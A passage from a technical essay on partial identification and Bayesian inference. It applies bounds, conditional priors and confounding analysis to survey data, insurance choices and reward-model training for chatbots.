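The developer could also offer a larger payment to a randomly chosen group of users. Suppose that 90% of this group answer and 55% of those prefer A, so the share of the whole group who prefer A is between 0.495 and 0.595. Because the group was chosen at random, this share should be the same in both groups and must lie in both ranges. The ranges overlap from 0.495 to 0.595, which excludes 0.60, the estimate that assumes silence in the first group was unrelated to preference. That assumption is therefore false, provided that the larger payment changes who answers but not what they say.

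Econometricians call the intersection of several ranges an intersection bound. The narrowest range may not affect this bound. In an example of Manski's, survival rates for three clinicians' patients lie in the ranges 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest, but removing it would not change the bound.

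### Bounds on rewards

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback, such as a comparison, as a constraint on the reward function. The identified set contains the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints. To bound any quantity, the analyst finds its smallest and largest values over that set.

Suppose again that the annotator's reward for an answer is the sum of $a$ for accuracy and $b$ for friendliness, both nonnegative. This time the analyst uses only which answer the annotator prefers, without assuming a logistic curve. These preferences don't determine the scale of the rewards, so the analyst sets $a + b = 10$. Before any further comparisons, $a$ could be anything from 0 to 10.

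The annotator prefers an accurate but curt answer to a friendly but wrong one, so $a \ge b$ and $a$ is at least 5. The annotator also prefers the friendly but wrong answer to a curt one that is only half accurate. If half the accuracy is worth half as much, then $b \ge a/2$, and $a$ is at most 6.67. Together, the two comparisons put $a$ between 5 and 6.67, so the amount by which accuracy outweighs friendliness, $a - b$, is between 0 and 3.33.

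With more unknowns, a computer must search for the smallest and largest values. If every constraint is linear, as here, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm for a wider class of problems, including those with demonstrations of good behaviour. They test it on a simulated driver, Alice, who assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The analyst wants to know how much more Alice values the policy of always steering right than that of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons leave a range of −0.62 to 1.02, so the analyst can't tell which policy Alice prefers. Most existing methods would pick one reward function from the identified set and report the result, without indicating that another function in the set could reverse it.

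Sometimes the analyst only needs to know which of two options a person prefers. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) counts a preference as identified only if it holds in every admissible preference ordering that fits the data. The analyst can check this by adding the opposite preference to the data and looking for a contradiction. For the annotator above, adding $b > a$ contradicts the first comparison, so the data show that accuracy is worth at least as much as friendliness.

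### Bounds on a population, and when they are sharp

When people's preferences differ, the unknowns can be the shares of the population with each possible set of preferences. In the earlier example, 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 90% choose B over C, and everyone always chooses the option they prefer. An analyst who sees only these percentages wants to predict how many people would choose A if all three options were available.

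The two comparisons that involve A already give a bound. At most 60% can rank A first, because only 60% prefer it to B. At most 40% prefer B to A and at most 40% prefer C to A, so at least 20% rank A first. The bound of 20% to 60% is valid, meaning it contains the truth if the assumptions hold. But it is not sharp, meaning it includes some values that are impossible given all the data and assumptions.

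The third comparison rules out most of the range. Anyone who prefers A to B but does not rank A first must rank C above A and A above B. These people prefer C to B, and only 10% of the population does, so at least $60\% - 10\% = 50\%$ rank A first. Some populations that match all three comparisons have exactly 50% ranking A first, and others have exactly 60%. Mixing them can produce any share in between, so the sharp bound is 50% to 60%. The single reward function that developers would fit to these comparisons predicts that about 40% would choose A, which is impossible under the assumptions.

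Scheid, Wan and colleagues (*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, 2026) study the general version of this problem, in which people may also choose noisily and there are infinitely many possible types of person. For example, a streaming service might want to predict how many people would watch a title if it added others to its catalogue. They prove that an analyst can reproduce every value in the identified set with a small number of types, at most two more than the number of restrictions the data impose. The analyst has to search for the right types, because a list fixed in advance may omit those that produce the extremes, which can make the range too narrow.

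*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) bounds the share of toxic responses in a set labelled by three older language models. Without assumptions about the models' accuracy, the share could be anything from 0 to 1, because the labels might have nothing to do with toxicity. One of the models, GPT-4, flagged 56.2% of 1,000 responses as toxic. If it flags at least 79.5% of toxic responses, the toxic share is at most $0.562/0.795 = 0.707$. If it clears at least 87.1% of non-toxic responses, the non-toxic share is at most $0.438/0.871 = 0.503$, so the toxic share is at least 0.497. Experts put the true share at 0.65.

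The other two models were less accurate and did not narrow this range. But if the analyst had kept only the number of models that flagged each response, and not which ones, the range would have widened to 0.348–0.731.

### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far treat observed shares as exact. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 users, 480 say they prefer A, 320 say they prefer B, and 200 don't answer. The estimated range for the share who prefer A is still 0.48 to 0.68, but both ends could be off by a few percentage points.

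One solution is to widen the range until it contains the whole identified set in at least 95% of surveys, which here gives about 0.449 to 0.709. Imbens and Manski (2004) proposed a slightly narrower interval that contains the true share, rather than the whole set, in 95% of surveys. The true share can't be near both ends of a wide range at once. If it is at the lower end, the interval misses it only when the survey overestimates that end, so the analyst can allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%. This gives about 0.454 to 0.704. With 100,000 users, the interval would be about 0.477 to 0.682. More data bring it closer to the identified set but never make it narrower than that set.

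Intersection bounds can be misleading because, when the analyst estimates several upper bounds and keeps the lowest, chance has often made that estimate too low. The range therefore tends to be too narrow, especially when several of the true upper bounds are close together. Scheid and colleagues give conditions under which ordinary standard errors still work for bounds that come from a linear program. The conditions require a single set of constraints to determine each end of the range, with no ties.

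The assumptions may contain estimates. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy on a limited number of responses, so they also repeated the calculation with cautious lower limits of 75.5% and 82.3% in place of the accuracy estimates of 79.5% and 87.1%. This widened the range for toxicity from 0.497–0.707 to 0.468–0.744.

### Insurance choices with unseen options

Bounds on preferences have been informative in a large set of real choices. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, 2021) studied 111,890 American households that bought car insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the amount it would pay towards collision damage before the insurer paid the rest. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, and a lower deductible cost more. A household that pays a lot for a low deductible appears to dislike risk. But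 the researchers did not know which options each household had considered. An agent might have mentioned only some of them, or a household might have ignored a deductible it could not afford.

Earlier studies had usually assumed that everyone considered every option. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household considered at least three of the five and chose the best option it considered. Its choice must then be one of its own top three, because it left at most two options unconsidered. Since 65.4% of households chose the $500 deductible, that deductible must be among the top three for at least 65.4% of them. This rules out any distribution of risk attitudes that implies a smaller share. The researchers obtained sharp bounds by applying such constraints to groups of households with different prices and accident risks. They assumed nothing about how households came to consider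 some options and not others, so the bounds hold even if more cautious households tended to consider different ones.

The results are reported as risk premiums. A person with a 10% chance of losing $1,000 loses $100 on average. The risk premium is the amount beyond $100 that the person would pay to avoid the gamble.

| Assumption about the options considered | Risk premium at average risk aversion (95% confidence interval) |
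|---|---|
| At least three, chosen in any way | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with every combination of a given size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with each option having its own chance of being considered | $211 to $216 |

The last two models also assume that the options a household considers are unrelated to its attitude to risk. Each gives an estimate that looks very precise, but the two estimates differ by almost $100. The wider range contains both and excludes zero, so the choices show some aversion to risk on average. Earlier studies had often found levels of risk aversion that economists considered implausibly high, including one with a premium of $267 at the average. The bounds do not rule out such levels, but much lower ones can also explain the choices.

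The data also rule out every household having considered all five options. About 15% of households chose the $200 deductible, which was almost never the best choice. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 saved a household as much on its premium as raising it from $200 to $250, but the first step added $100 to the cost of an accident and the second only $50. A household that found the first step worthwhile should therefore have taken the second. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its attitude to risk, and found that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five.

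These bounds also depend on other assumptions, including a particular form of utility function and a flexible but specific family of distributions for risk aversion. The main results assume that households make no random errors when comparing the options they consider. Adding errors with a standard deviation equal to 10% of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles barely changed the range for average risk aversion. At 50%, the results no longer excluded the possibility that every household was indifferent to risk.

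Annotators may also overlook options, for instance by reading only the first of two answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that comparisons alone can't separate an annotator's reward from their attention and default habits. The insurance method can't help if everyone might have considered only one option, since any choice would then be compatible with any preference. But a limit on how often this happens is enough to give bounds. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A and at most 10% read only one answer. The true share for A is then between 50%, if all the inattentive annotators chose A but would have preferred B, and 70%, if they all chose B but would have preferred A.

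### When the assumptions are wrong

A bound is only guaranteed to contain the truth if its assumptions hold. In the survey of users, suppose that 80% of the silent users prefer A, perhaps because satisfied users see no reason to reply. The true share is then $0.48 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. This lies within the range of 0.48 to 0.68, but a developer who assumed that silent users favour A no more than respondents would report 0.48 to 0.60, which excludes it. A larger survey would make this worse, because the confidence interval would shrink towards that incorrect range.

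Sometimes the data show that an assumption is false. Suppose that in the group offered a larger payment, 80% of those who answer prefer A instead of 55%. Their range is then 0.72 to 0.82, which does not overlap with the first group's range of 0.48 to 0.68. The identified set is therefore empty, so at least one assumption must be false, but the empty set doesn't show which. The payment may have changed what people said, or the groups may not have been random.

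In a finite sample, an empty set may also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues propose a test that finds the smallest change to the observed shares that would make them consistent with the assumptions. The analyst rejects the assumptions if sampling error is unlikely to account for a change that large. Barseghyan and colleagues could not reject their main model, but they rejected the one in which every combination of options is equally likely. That model put the 25th percentile of households' risk premiums at about $87, above the upper bound of $78.

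A non-empty set does not confirm the assumptions. In the original survey, the assumption that answers are missing at random fits the data perfectly, whatever the users who didn't answer think. False assumptions can also make the results look more precise. If 75% of those who answer in the better-paid group prefer A, that group's range is 0.675 to 0.775, which overlaps with the first group's range only from 0.675 to 0.68. The overlap is narrow because the two groups almost contradict each other, not because the measurement is unusually exact. That near-contradiction would be a reason to check whether the larger payment had influenced the answers.

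## What does a Bayesian learner conclude from unlimited data?

Bayes's rule still gives an answer when a parameter is unidentifiable, but part of that answer comes from the prior, however much data the analyst collects. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", which San Martín and González (2010) cite as a remarkable example of the controversy over the subject.

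### Splitting the prior in two

In the survey of users, 80% answer and 60% of those prefer A, while the share $q$ of silent users who prefer A is unknown. Let $\lambda$ stand for the two quantities the survey measures, the share of users who answer and the share of those who prefer A. Any prior over $\lambda$ and $q$ splits into two factors:

$$p(\lambda, q) = p(\lambda)\, p(q \mid \lambda)$$

The factor $p(q \mid \lambda)$ is the conditional prior. It describes what the analyst would believe about the silent users if someone revealed the exact survey results in advance. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the silent users' opinions make no difference to the recorded answers $D$, so the likelihood is $p(D \mid \lambda)$ and does not contain $q$. Bayes's rule then gives

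$$p(\lambda, q \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \lambda)\,p(\lambda)}{p(D)}\; p(q \mid \lambda) = p(\lambda \mid D)\; p(q \mid \lambda)$$

The data change only the first factor, $p(\lambda \mid D)$, which concentrates on the true value $\lambda_0$ as the survey grows. The posterior for $q$ then approaches $p(q \mid \lambda_0)$. Unlimited data therefore establish only that the share of all users who prefer A lies between 0.48 and 0.68, and the conditional prior alone determines how probability is distributed within that range.

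Poirier applied this split to many models. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derived the large-sample approximation to the posterior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) extended the result to models in which no obvious choice of $\lambda$ makes the data uninformative about everything else. In the simplest of these cases, the limiting posterior is the prior restricted to the identified set, so an analyst can compute it without lengthy simulation.

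Most of the uncertainty in the survey remains no matter how much data the analyst collects. If the analyst considers every value of $q$ equally likely, the posterior standard deviation for the share who prefer A is about 0.060 with 1,000 users and 0.058 with unlimited users.

The analyst's beliefs about the target can still change a great deal, since before the survey the share could have been anything from 0 to 1. Florens and Simoni (2021) emphasise in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that even beliefs about $q$ can change if the prior links $q$ to something the data reveal. Suppose the analyst believes that the silent users' share is within 10 points of the respondents' share, but has no idea what the respondents' share is. If the survey then shows that 60% of respondents prefer A, the analyst concludes that $q$ is between 0.50 and 0.70. The survey changes the analyst's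 beliefs about people who never answered it, but only because of the assumed link, which the survey did not test.

### Three priors for the silent users

Three analysts receive the same unlimited data. The first has a uniform prior on $q$. The second expects nearly all silent users to prefer B and uses a Beta(1,19) prior, which has a mean of 0.05 and gives little probability to values above 0.2. The third, like the first, has no view about $q$, but puts a uniform prior on $q^2$, the chance that two randomly chosen silent users both prefer A.

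| Prior | Mean share who prefer A | 95% credible interval | Probability that most users prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $q$ | 0.58 | 0.485 to 0.675 | 0.90 |
| Beta(1,19) on $q$ | 0.49 | 0.480 to 0.515 | 0.14 |
| Uniform on $q^2$ | 0.61 | 0.512 to 0.677 | 0.99 |

A credible interval is a range that contains the target with the stated posterior probability. The last column follows because A has a majority whenever $q$ exceeds 0.1. The probability that $q > 0.1$ is $1 - 0.1 = 0.90$ under the uniform prior, $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ under the Beta prior, and $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ under the prior that is uniform on $q^2$.

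The analyst with a strong opinion predictably disagrees with the others. The two analysts with flat priors also disagree, which is more awkward because both chose their priors to express no opinion. One thinks there is a 10% chance that A lacks a majority, while the other thinks the chance is 1%. They differ because a prior that is flat on one scale slopes on another, and the data don't favour either scale.

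Adding more unknowns can also make a flat prior favor some values of a parameter over others. Liao and Jiang (2010), in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, note that a flat prior on several parameters together need not give a flat posterior for each one, because of the shape of the identified set. When every split of 10 between accuracy and friendliness was equally likely, accuracy had a mean of 5 and a 50% chance of being worth more than half the total. Suppose the analyst adds brevity, with no change in the annotator, and treats every way of dividing 10 among the three qualities as equally likely. The mean for accuracy then falls to 3.3, and its chance of being worth more than half the total falls to 25%.

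The same thing happens if the analyst divides the silent users into groups. Suppose half of them never opened the survey and half opened it and gave up. If the analyst puts independent uniform priors on the share who prefer A in each group, the limits are still 0.48 and 0.68, but the probability of a majority rises from 0.90 to 0.98. With four equal groups it exceeds 0.998. For A to lack a majority, almost everyone in every group must prefer B, which the independent priors make unlikely. If the groups' opinions are correlated, the extra confidence is unfounded.

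The conditional prior is the belief about accuracy given the sum. It is easy to confuse with the original belief about accuracy restricted to the possible range, but the two can differ. In the example with two qualities, suppose each value has an exponential prior with a mean of 5, and the data fix the sum at 10. An analyst who takes the original prior for accuracy and removes everything above 10 gets a mean of about 3.4, but the correct mean is 5. With the sum fixed, a high value for accuracy requires a low value for friendliness, which is likely under the prior, and this exactly offsets the low prior probability of a high value for accuracy.

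### Credible intervals can miss the truth

When data identify a value, Bayesian credible intervals and confidence intervals usually agree in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide show that the two kinds of interval differ under partial identification. Confidence intervals extend slightly beyond the estimated identified set, but the Bayesian intervals they study, which contain the values with the highest posterior density, exclude parts of it.

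With 100,000 users, the analyst with the uniform prior reports a credible interval of roughly 0.485 to 0.675, which is narrower than the confidence interval of 0.477 to 0.682. If only 1% of silent users prefer A, the true share is 0.482, which is outside the credible interval. The credible interval from a larger survey of the same population would exclude it too. *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) makes the general point that, for any particular truth, the chance that the interval contains it tends to either 0% or 100% as the data grow.

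In one of Gustafson's examples, researchers estimate how common a trait is using an imperfect classifier. They know that it detects at least 70% of people who have the trait and clears at least 90% of those who don't, and they use uniform priors above these limits. It flags 25% of people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 36%. As the sample grows, the chance that a 90% credible interval contains the true figure approaches 100% if that figure is 31%, but zero if it is 33%. The decline toward zero is slow, so with moderate samples the interval may still contain the true figure quite often.

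A Bayesian can reply that the interval is meant to contain the truth 95% of the time on average over the prior, not at every point of the identified set. If the true value of $q$ varies from one survey to another as the prior describes, 95% of the intervals contain it, at any sample size and with or without identification. With the uniform prior, the interval misses $q$ in the 5% of surveys where $q$ is below 0.025 or above 0.975. A confidence interval contains $q$ more often in those surveys because it is wider in all surveys.

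Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, defend judging intervals by how often they contain the truth on average across studies. A laboratory that studies many different questions never repeats a study under exactly the same truth, so it may reasonably care about how many of its reports are right overall. This argument is persuasive when errors are equally serious in every study. It is less persuasive for a developer who trains one chatbot for one population and wants to know whether its particular interval is right.

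The average guarantee also requires the prior to match the actual frequencies. Suppose the silent users' shares across many surveys follow the Beta(1,19) distribution, but the analyst uses the uniform prior, which is too broad. With unlimited data, only 62% of the 95% intervals contain the true share. Too narrow a prior is much worse. If the shares are really uniform and the analyst uses the Beta(1,19) prior, only 18% of the intervals contain the true share.

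Neither can be detected from the data. Gustafson proves that, under the prior, the chance of failure is the same whatever value the identified quantities take. A surprising value of $\lambda$ therefore does not by itself make the interval for all users less reliable. A developer who expected 90% of respondents to prefer A and found 60% might reasonably distrust the prior, but the survey has now measured $\lambda$, and the interval fails because of what the silent users think.

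### What prior knowledge can add

A conditional prior can help because people often know something about what the data leave out. Gustafson and Greenland illustrate the gain with 500,000 simulated studies of whether various exposures cause disease. Most effects are close to zero, as epidemiologists usually find. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals average 0.62 in length, and 17% of the effects flagged as important are negligible. A Bayesian who knows how effects vary between studies gets the same 95% coverage with intervals that average 0.33 in length, and only 0.6% of the flagged effects are negligible. However, this Bayesian misses slightly more real effects.

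They then gave the Bayesian several wrong priors. Coverage stayed between about 90% and 97%, whereas it fell to 18% in the survey example, because the simulated data identified the effects and each study partly corrected the prior. Nothing in the survey corrects a prior on $q$.

Gustafson and Greenland give a different argument for using priors in unidentified problems, which is that an analyst who refuses to use one usually makes a stronger assumption instead. With 100,000 users, an analyst who assumes that silence is unrelated to preference reports a 95% interval of about 0.597 to 0.603. This interval contains the truth only if the silent users' share is between about 0.58 and 0.62. In effect, the analyst has used a prior that puts all its probability on $q = 0.60$. Florens and Simoni call identification obtained from such a one-point prior "completely artificial". A broad prior on $q$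 is clearly better than this, but that does not show it is better than reporting the bounds.

In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011), Gustafson asks whether the shape of the posterior inside the identified set adds anything useful to the bounds. One example is a medical trial in which some people never take the treatment and others always take it, whatever group they are assigned to, so the data cannot show how they would have fared if they had done the opposite. Gustafson drew 10,000 possible truths from the prior and, for each one, compared the Bayesian posterior with cruder distributions over the same identified set, such as a flat one. In this example and another from genetics, the posterior density at the true value was typically 10% to 15% higher than the density under the cruder distributions.

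Some of that gain came from the data. Two trials can have the same identified set but different posteriors, just as the survey's limits stay at 0.48 and 0.68 whether the silent users form one group or two. If the survey records why people didn't answer, the analyst learns the sizes of the groups. This changes the shape of the posterior, provided the prior treats the groups' opinions as independent. Gustafson concludes that unlimited data can reveal more than the identified set. But in the trial, this extra information raised the density at the truth by only 2.4%, and in the genetics example the gain was negligible.

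These comparisons favour the Bayesian by design, because Gustafson drew the true parameter values from the same prior that the analyst used. As a robustness check, Gustafson made people who ignore their assignment far rarer than the prior implied, and the Bayesian still had the advantage. But the data reveal how many such people there are. The conditional prior, which covers what the data don't reveal (how these people would have fared otherwise), stayed exactly right, so the check can't show what happens when that prior is wrong.

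Both the possible gain and the possible loss are larger when the prior is more concentrated. If the silent users' shares follow a Beta(1,19) distribution, an analyst who uses that distribution as the prior typically assigns about seven times as much density to the true value as one who uses a uniform prior. But if $q$ is 0.8, the Beta prior gives the true value a density of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

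Records from earlier surveys can supply a justified prior. If the developer had followed up the silent users in twenty earlier surveys, the analyst could use the results to build a hierarchical prior for the next one, treating each survey's $q$ as a draw from a common distribution and estimating that distribution from the earlier draws. This requires that someone observed $q$ at least some of the time, because twenty surveys without any follow-up provide no more information about silent users than one.

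A Bayesian who has no such records can stop before the conditional prior comes in. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, place the posterior on the identified set itself. In the survey, that means reporting beliefs about the two endpoints, which depend only on $\lambda$ and become exact as the number of users grows. Liao and Simoni prove that the resulting credible sets also have the correct coverage in repeated samples. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extend this approach to choices that depend on continuous characteristics, such as price. They also show that the posterior probability of an empty identified set reliably reveals, with enough data, when the assumptions contradict the data. (Another option, robust Bayes, keeps the conditional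 prior but uses every possible one instead of choosing.)

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ramachandran and Amir brought the Bayesian approach to reward learning in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They put a prior on reward functions, assumed that an expert is more likely to take actions with higher long-run value, and used random sampling to explore the posterior. Their method avoids picking one reward function from the many that fit, but it still requires choosing a conditional prior.

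In the task with two paths, unlimited comparisons establish only that the return of path a exceeds that of path b by 0.1. Suppose the learner's prior treats the four rewards as independent, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After unlimited data, the reward for the step into a has a posterior mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.85, so the data have barely changed the learner's beliefs about this reward.

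The learner now has to predict which path is better if the episode ends at a. Path a remains better only if the reward for the lost second step was less than about 0.11, which has a probability of 54% under this prior. Another learner, who expects rewards to come mostly at the start and gives the second-step rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, reaches 87% from the same comparisons. Both priors make the shaped rewards of −8 and 10 practically impossible, although those rewards fit the data perfectly.

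A normal prior is at least proper. Poirier warns that an improper prior, which spreads belief evenly over an unlimited range, may lead to an improper posterior. If someone tried to be neutral about the level of a reward by treating every real number as equally likely, they would have no valid probabilities for that level even after seeing the data.

Bayesians can also relax the assumption about how choices relate to rewards. In *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Norets and Shimizu (2023) let the random influences on choices follow a flexible mixture of distributions instead of the usual distribution that yields the logistic formula. The parameters of people's utility are then only partially identified, and the posterior concentrates on the identified set. In their simulations, the standard model gave misleading results when its assumption about randomness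 was false, especially in predictions about new conditions. When they applied the flexible model to data on medical care and absence from work, uncertainty about both the parameters and the predictions increased, partly because the flexible model makes weaker assumptions.

### Where a reward model gets its prior

Developers who fit an ordinary reward model don't write down a prior, but their training procedure acts as a prior because it has to select one member of the identified set.

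Suppose a reward model has one weight for accuracy and one for friendliness, and the comparisons it learns from determine only that the weights sum to 10. The developer uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the fit. Each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, because the two qualities are always present or absent together. If both weights start at zero, they end at 5 each. If they start at 3 and 1, they end at 6 and 4, because training preserves the initial difference of 2.

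The result also depends on how the network represents the qualities. Suppose it encodes friendliness with a number twice as large as the one for accuracy. Each adjustment then changes the weight on friendliness twice as much, and that weight also multiplies a number twice as large, so if both weights start at zero, training ends with friendliness contributing 8 to the reward and accuracy 2. A large language model learns its representations in pretraining, before it is trained on any preference data. If some qualities are more prominent in those representations than others, they will tend to contribute more to the reward when the comparisons don't separate them. Training a deep network also changes the representations, so it does not follow this arithmetic exactly.

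Regularisation, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and in the simple version of the example it favours 5 and 5. As data accumulate, a small penalty becomes irrelevant to the estimated sum of the weights. But every split of that sum fits the data equally well, so even a tiny penalty determines the split.

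A preference for simple models can do more harm. In *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, Jiang and Li (2015) give an example in which a quantity's true value is 0.1, but the data show only that it is between −0.1 and 0.3. One candidate model says that the value is exactly zero, and the others allow a range. If the prior favours simplicity strongly enough, the posterior settles on zero, because that is the simplest model that fits the data. Jiang and Li recommend averaging over all the models that fit instead of selecting one. In reward learning, if the responses in each pair have the same length, a strong penalty on complexity could similarly lead a developer to conclude that people don't care about length.

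A Bayesian reward model shows the leftover uncertainty by putting a probability distribution on some or all of the network's weights. With two independent normal priors that have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated value of accuracy in the example is 5, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 6.4. With a standard deviation of 10, the interval is about −9 to 19. The prior's standard deviation alone determines the width of the interval in this example, and developers often choose it for convenience in training.

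### When several reward models agree

Exact Bayesian calculations are impractical for large networks, so developers often train an ensemble instead. They fit several reward models to the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and treat disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty.

In the example with two weights, training each model in an ensemble leaves the difference between its weights unchanged. If the starting weights are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the models' values for accuracy centre on 5, and 95% of them lie between about 3.6 and 6.4. A Bayesian learner whose prior has the same standard deviation gets the same interval. The models agree more closely than the data require because their starting weights were close together, so their agreement is not evidence about the annotator.

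Real reward models usually have much more in common than that, since developers often build the whole ensemble from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested the effect of this. Reward models that performed similarly on ordinary test comparisons could give quite different rewards once training against them had changed a chatbot's responses. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when only the later training differed. Even then, training led chatbots to produce responses that every member overrated, because the members shared some errors.

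More recent experiments also point to pretraining. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025), public reward models scored every possible one-token answer (a word or part of a word) to value-laden questions. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially in which answers they ranked highest. Few preference datasets contain one-word answers to such questions, so the comparisons in them probably did little to constrain these scores.

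*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), also by Christian and colleagues, traces some of these differences to the base models. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as independence and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words associated with communion, meaning warmth and connection to others. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it already appeared in the base models' word probabilities. A conditional prior would behave this way. But no finite experiment can show that the difference would survive unlimited data, and some of it might disappear with more comparisons that bear on these values.

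Developers who use an ensemble to decide which comparisons to collect next can therefore miss the ones they most need. If ten reward models all attribute 8 out of 10 points to friendliness because they share a base model, their scores will show no uncertainty about accuracy. Comparing an accurate but curt answer with a friendly but wrong one would expose the error, but the models' agreement gives developers no reason to collect that comparison.

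## What happens when a hidden trait of annotators affects the data?

Chatbot users often write their own prompts and then choose between two answers, so the people who judge answers to one kind of question may differ from those who judge another. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who are more likely to ask about niche topics that lead to complex, jargon-filled answers, and also more likely to prefer such answers. A developer who trains a reward model on these choices may conclude that people in general like detailed medical answers, when the choices mostly reflect what experts like.

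Expertise is a confounder here, meaning a trait that affects both which comparisons a person makes and how they answer them. Confounding arises because people with different values end up judging different things, whereas ordinary disagreement exists even when developers assign comparisons at random. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because experts will still write most of the specialised prompts.

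Whether this matters depends on whose preferences the developer wants to know. If only experts will ask such questions, and the developer wants to please whoever asks, the experts' choices are the right ones to learn from. Problems arise when the developer uses their choices to predict what other people would prefer, or when the reward model also scores detailed answers higher on everyday prompts.

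### When choices have a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt and its two answers like a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice like the outcome. Let $L(x; y, y')$ be 1 if a person would choose answer $y$ over $y'$ when shown prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. Everyone has such a potential choice for every prompt and pair of answers, but the dataset contains only the choices people made about what they saw. Three assumptions bridge the gap:

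- Consistency: the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the texts they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: people's potential choices are unrelated to which texts they saw.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Together they imply that

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']$$

The left side is the share of all people who would choose $y$. The right side, which can be estimated from the data, is the share who chose $y$ among those who saw that comparison.

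The medical experts violate unconfoundedness. If the developer records each person's expertise, the assumptions need to hold only among experts and among non-experts separately. Rawat demonstrates this correction with simulated engines. A hidden grade makes some engines wear out faster, and the operator, who can see the grade, keeps those engines more often. An analyst who ignores the grade estimates that keeping an engine wears it out 60% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and values a maintenance policy at 4.75 rather than its true 5.34. If the analyst records the grade and averages over it, the estimated value is 5.36.

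Positivity can't hold literally for text, since almost every possible prompt is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, and that all combinations of these features can occur. Some combinations are rare, such as answers that are both complete and short. They trained reward models on answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two scores. They tested the models on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation in the training data to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. These models had some informative examples, but too few, so more data would eventually help.

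### An experiment with two objectives

For their main experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, the dataset on which Siththaranjan and colleagues had tested their reward models. The annotators' objective affected both the prompts they wrote and the responses they chose. Those judging helpfulness asked for assistance, while those judging harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels to this dataset, so every pair of answers had a judgement under both objectives. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the objective. At 100%, the helpfulness judges see only requests for assistance, as in the original data. At 50%, prompt type is unrelated to the objective, as it would be if the developer assigned prompts at random. Each training set had 30,000 examples.

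The experiment compared three reward models that each took the annotator's objective as an input. The base model added the objective to the text. The multihead model first built a shared representation of the text, then used a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model also had a second network that was trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training penalised the representation when those predictions were accurate. The penalty was meant to remove information about the prompt type that was irrelevant to the reward.

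| Training examples where prompt type matched objective | Base, mismatched tests | Multihead, mismatched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests | Adversarial, matched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

On mismatched tests, the models had to predict, for example, how someone concerned with helpfulness would judge answers to a provocative prompt. When the training data contained no such cases, all three models did little better than chance. The adversarial model was the best of the three at 90% confounding but the worst at 100%. Better design helped only when the training data contained some mismatched examples. A developer who tested the models only on matched examples would have been misled, because accuracy on those examples was highest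 when confounding was most severe.

Real developers face a harder problem because they usually don't know each user's objective. The labels for mismatched cases were also synthetic, so the exact accuracies may not hold for people.

### Bounds for the expert prompts

Suppose 30% of users write a certain kind of specialised prompt, and 80% of them prefer the more detailed of two answers. The developer wants to know what share of all users would prefer the detailed answer if they were asked. If $q$ is the share among the other 70%, the answer is

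$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70\,q = 0.24 + 0.7q$$

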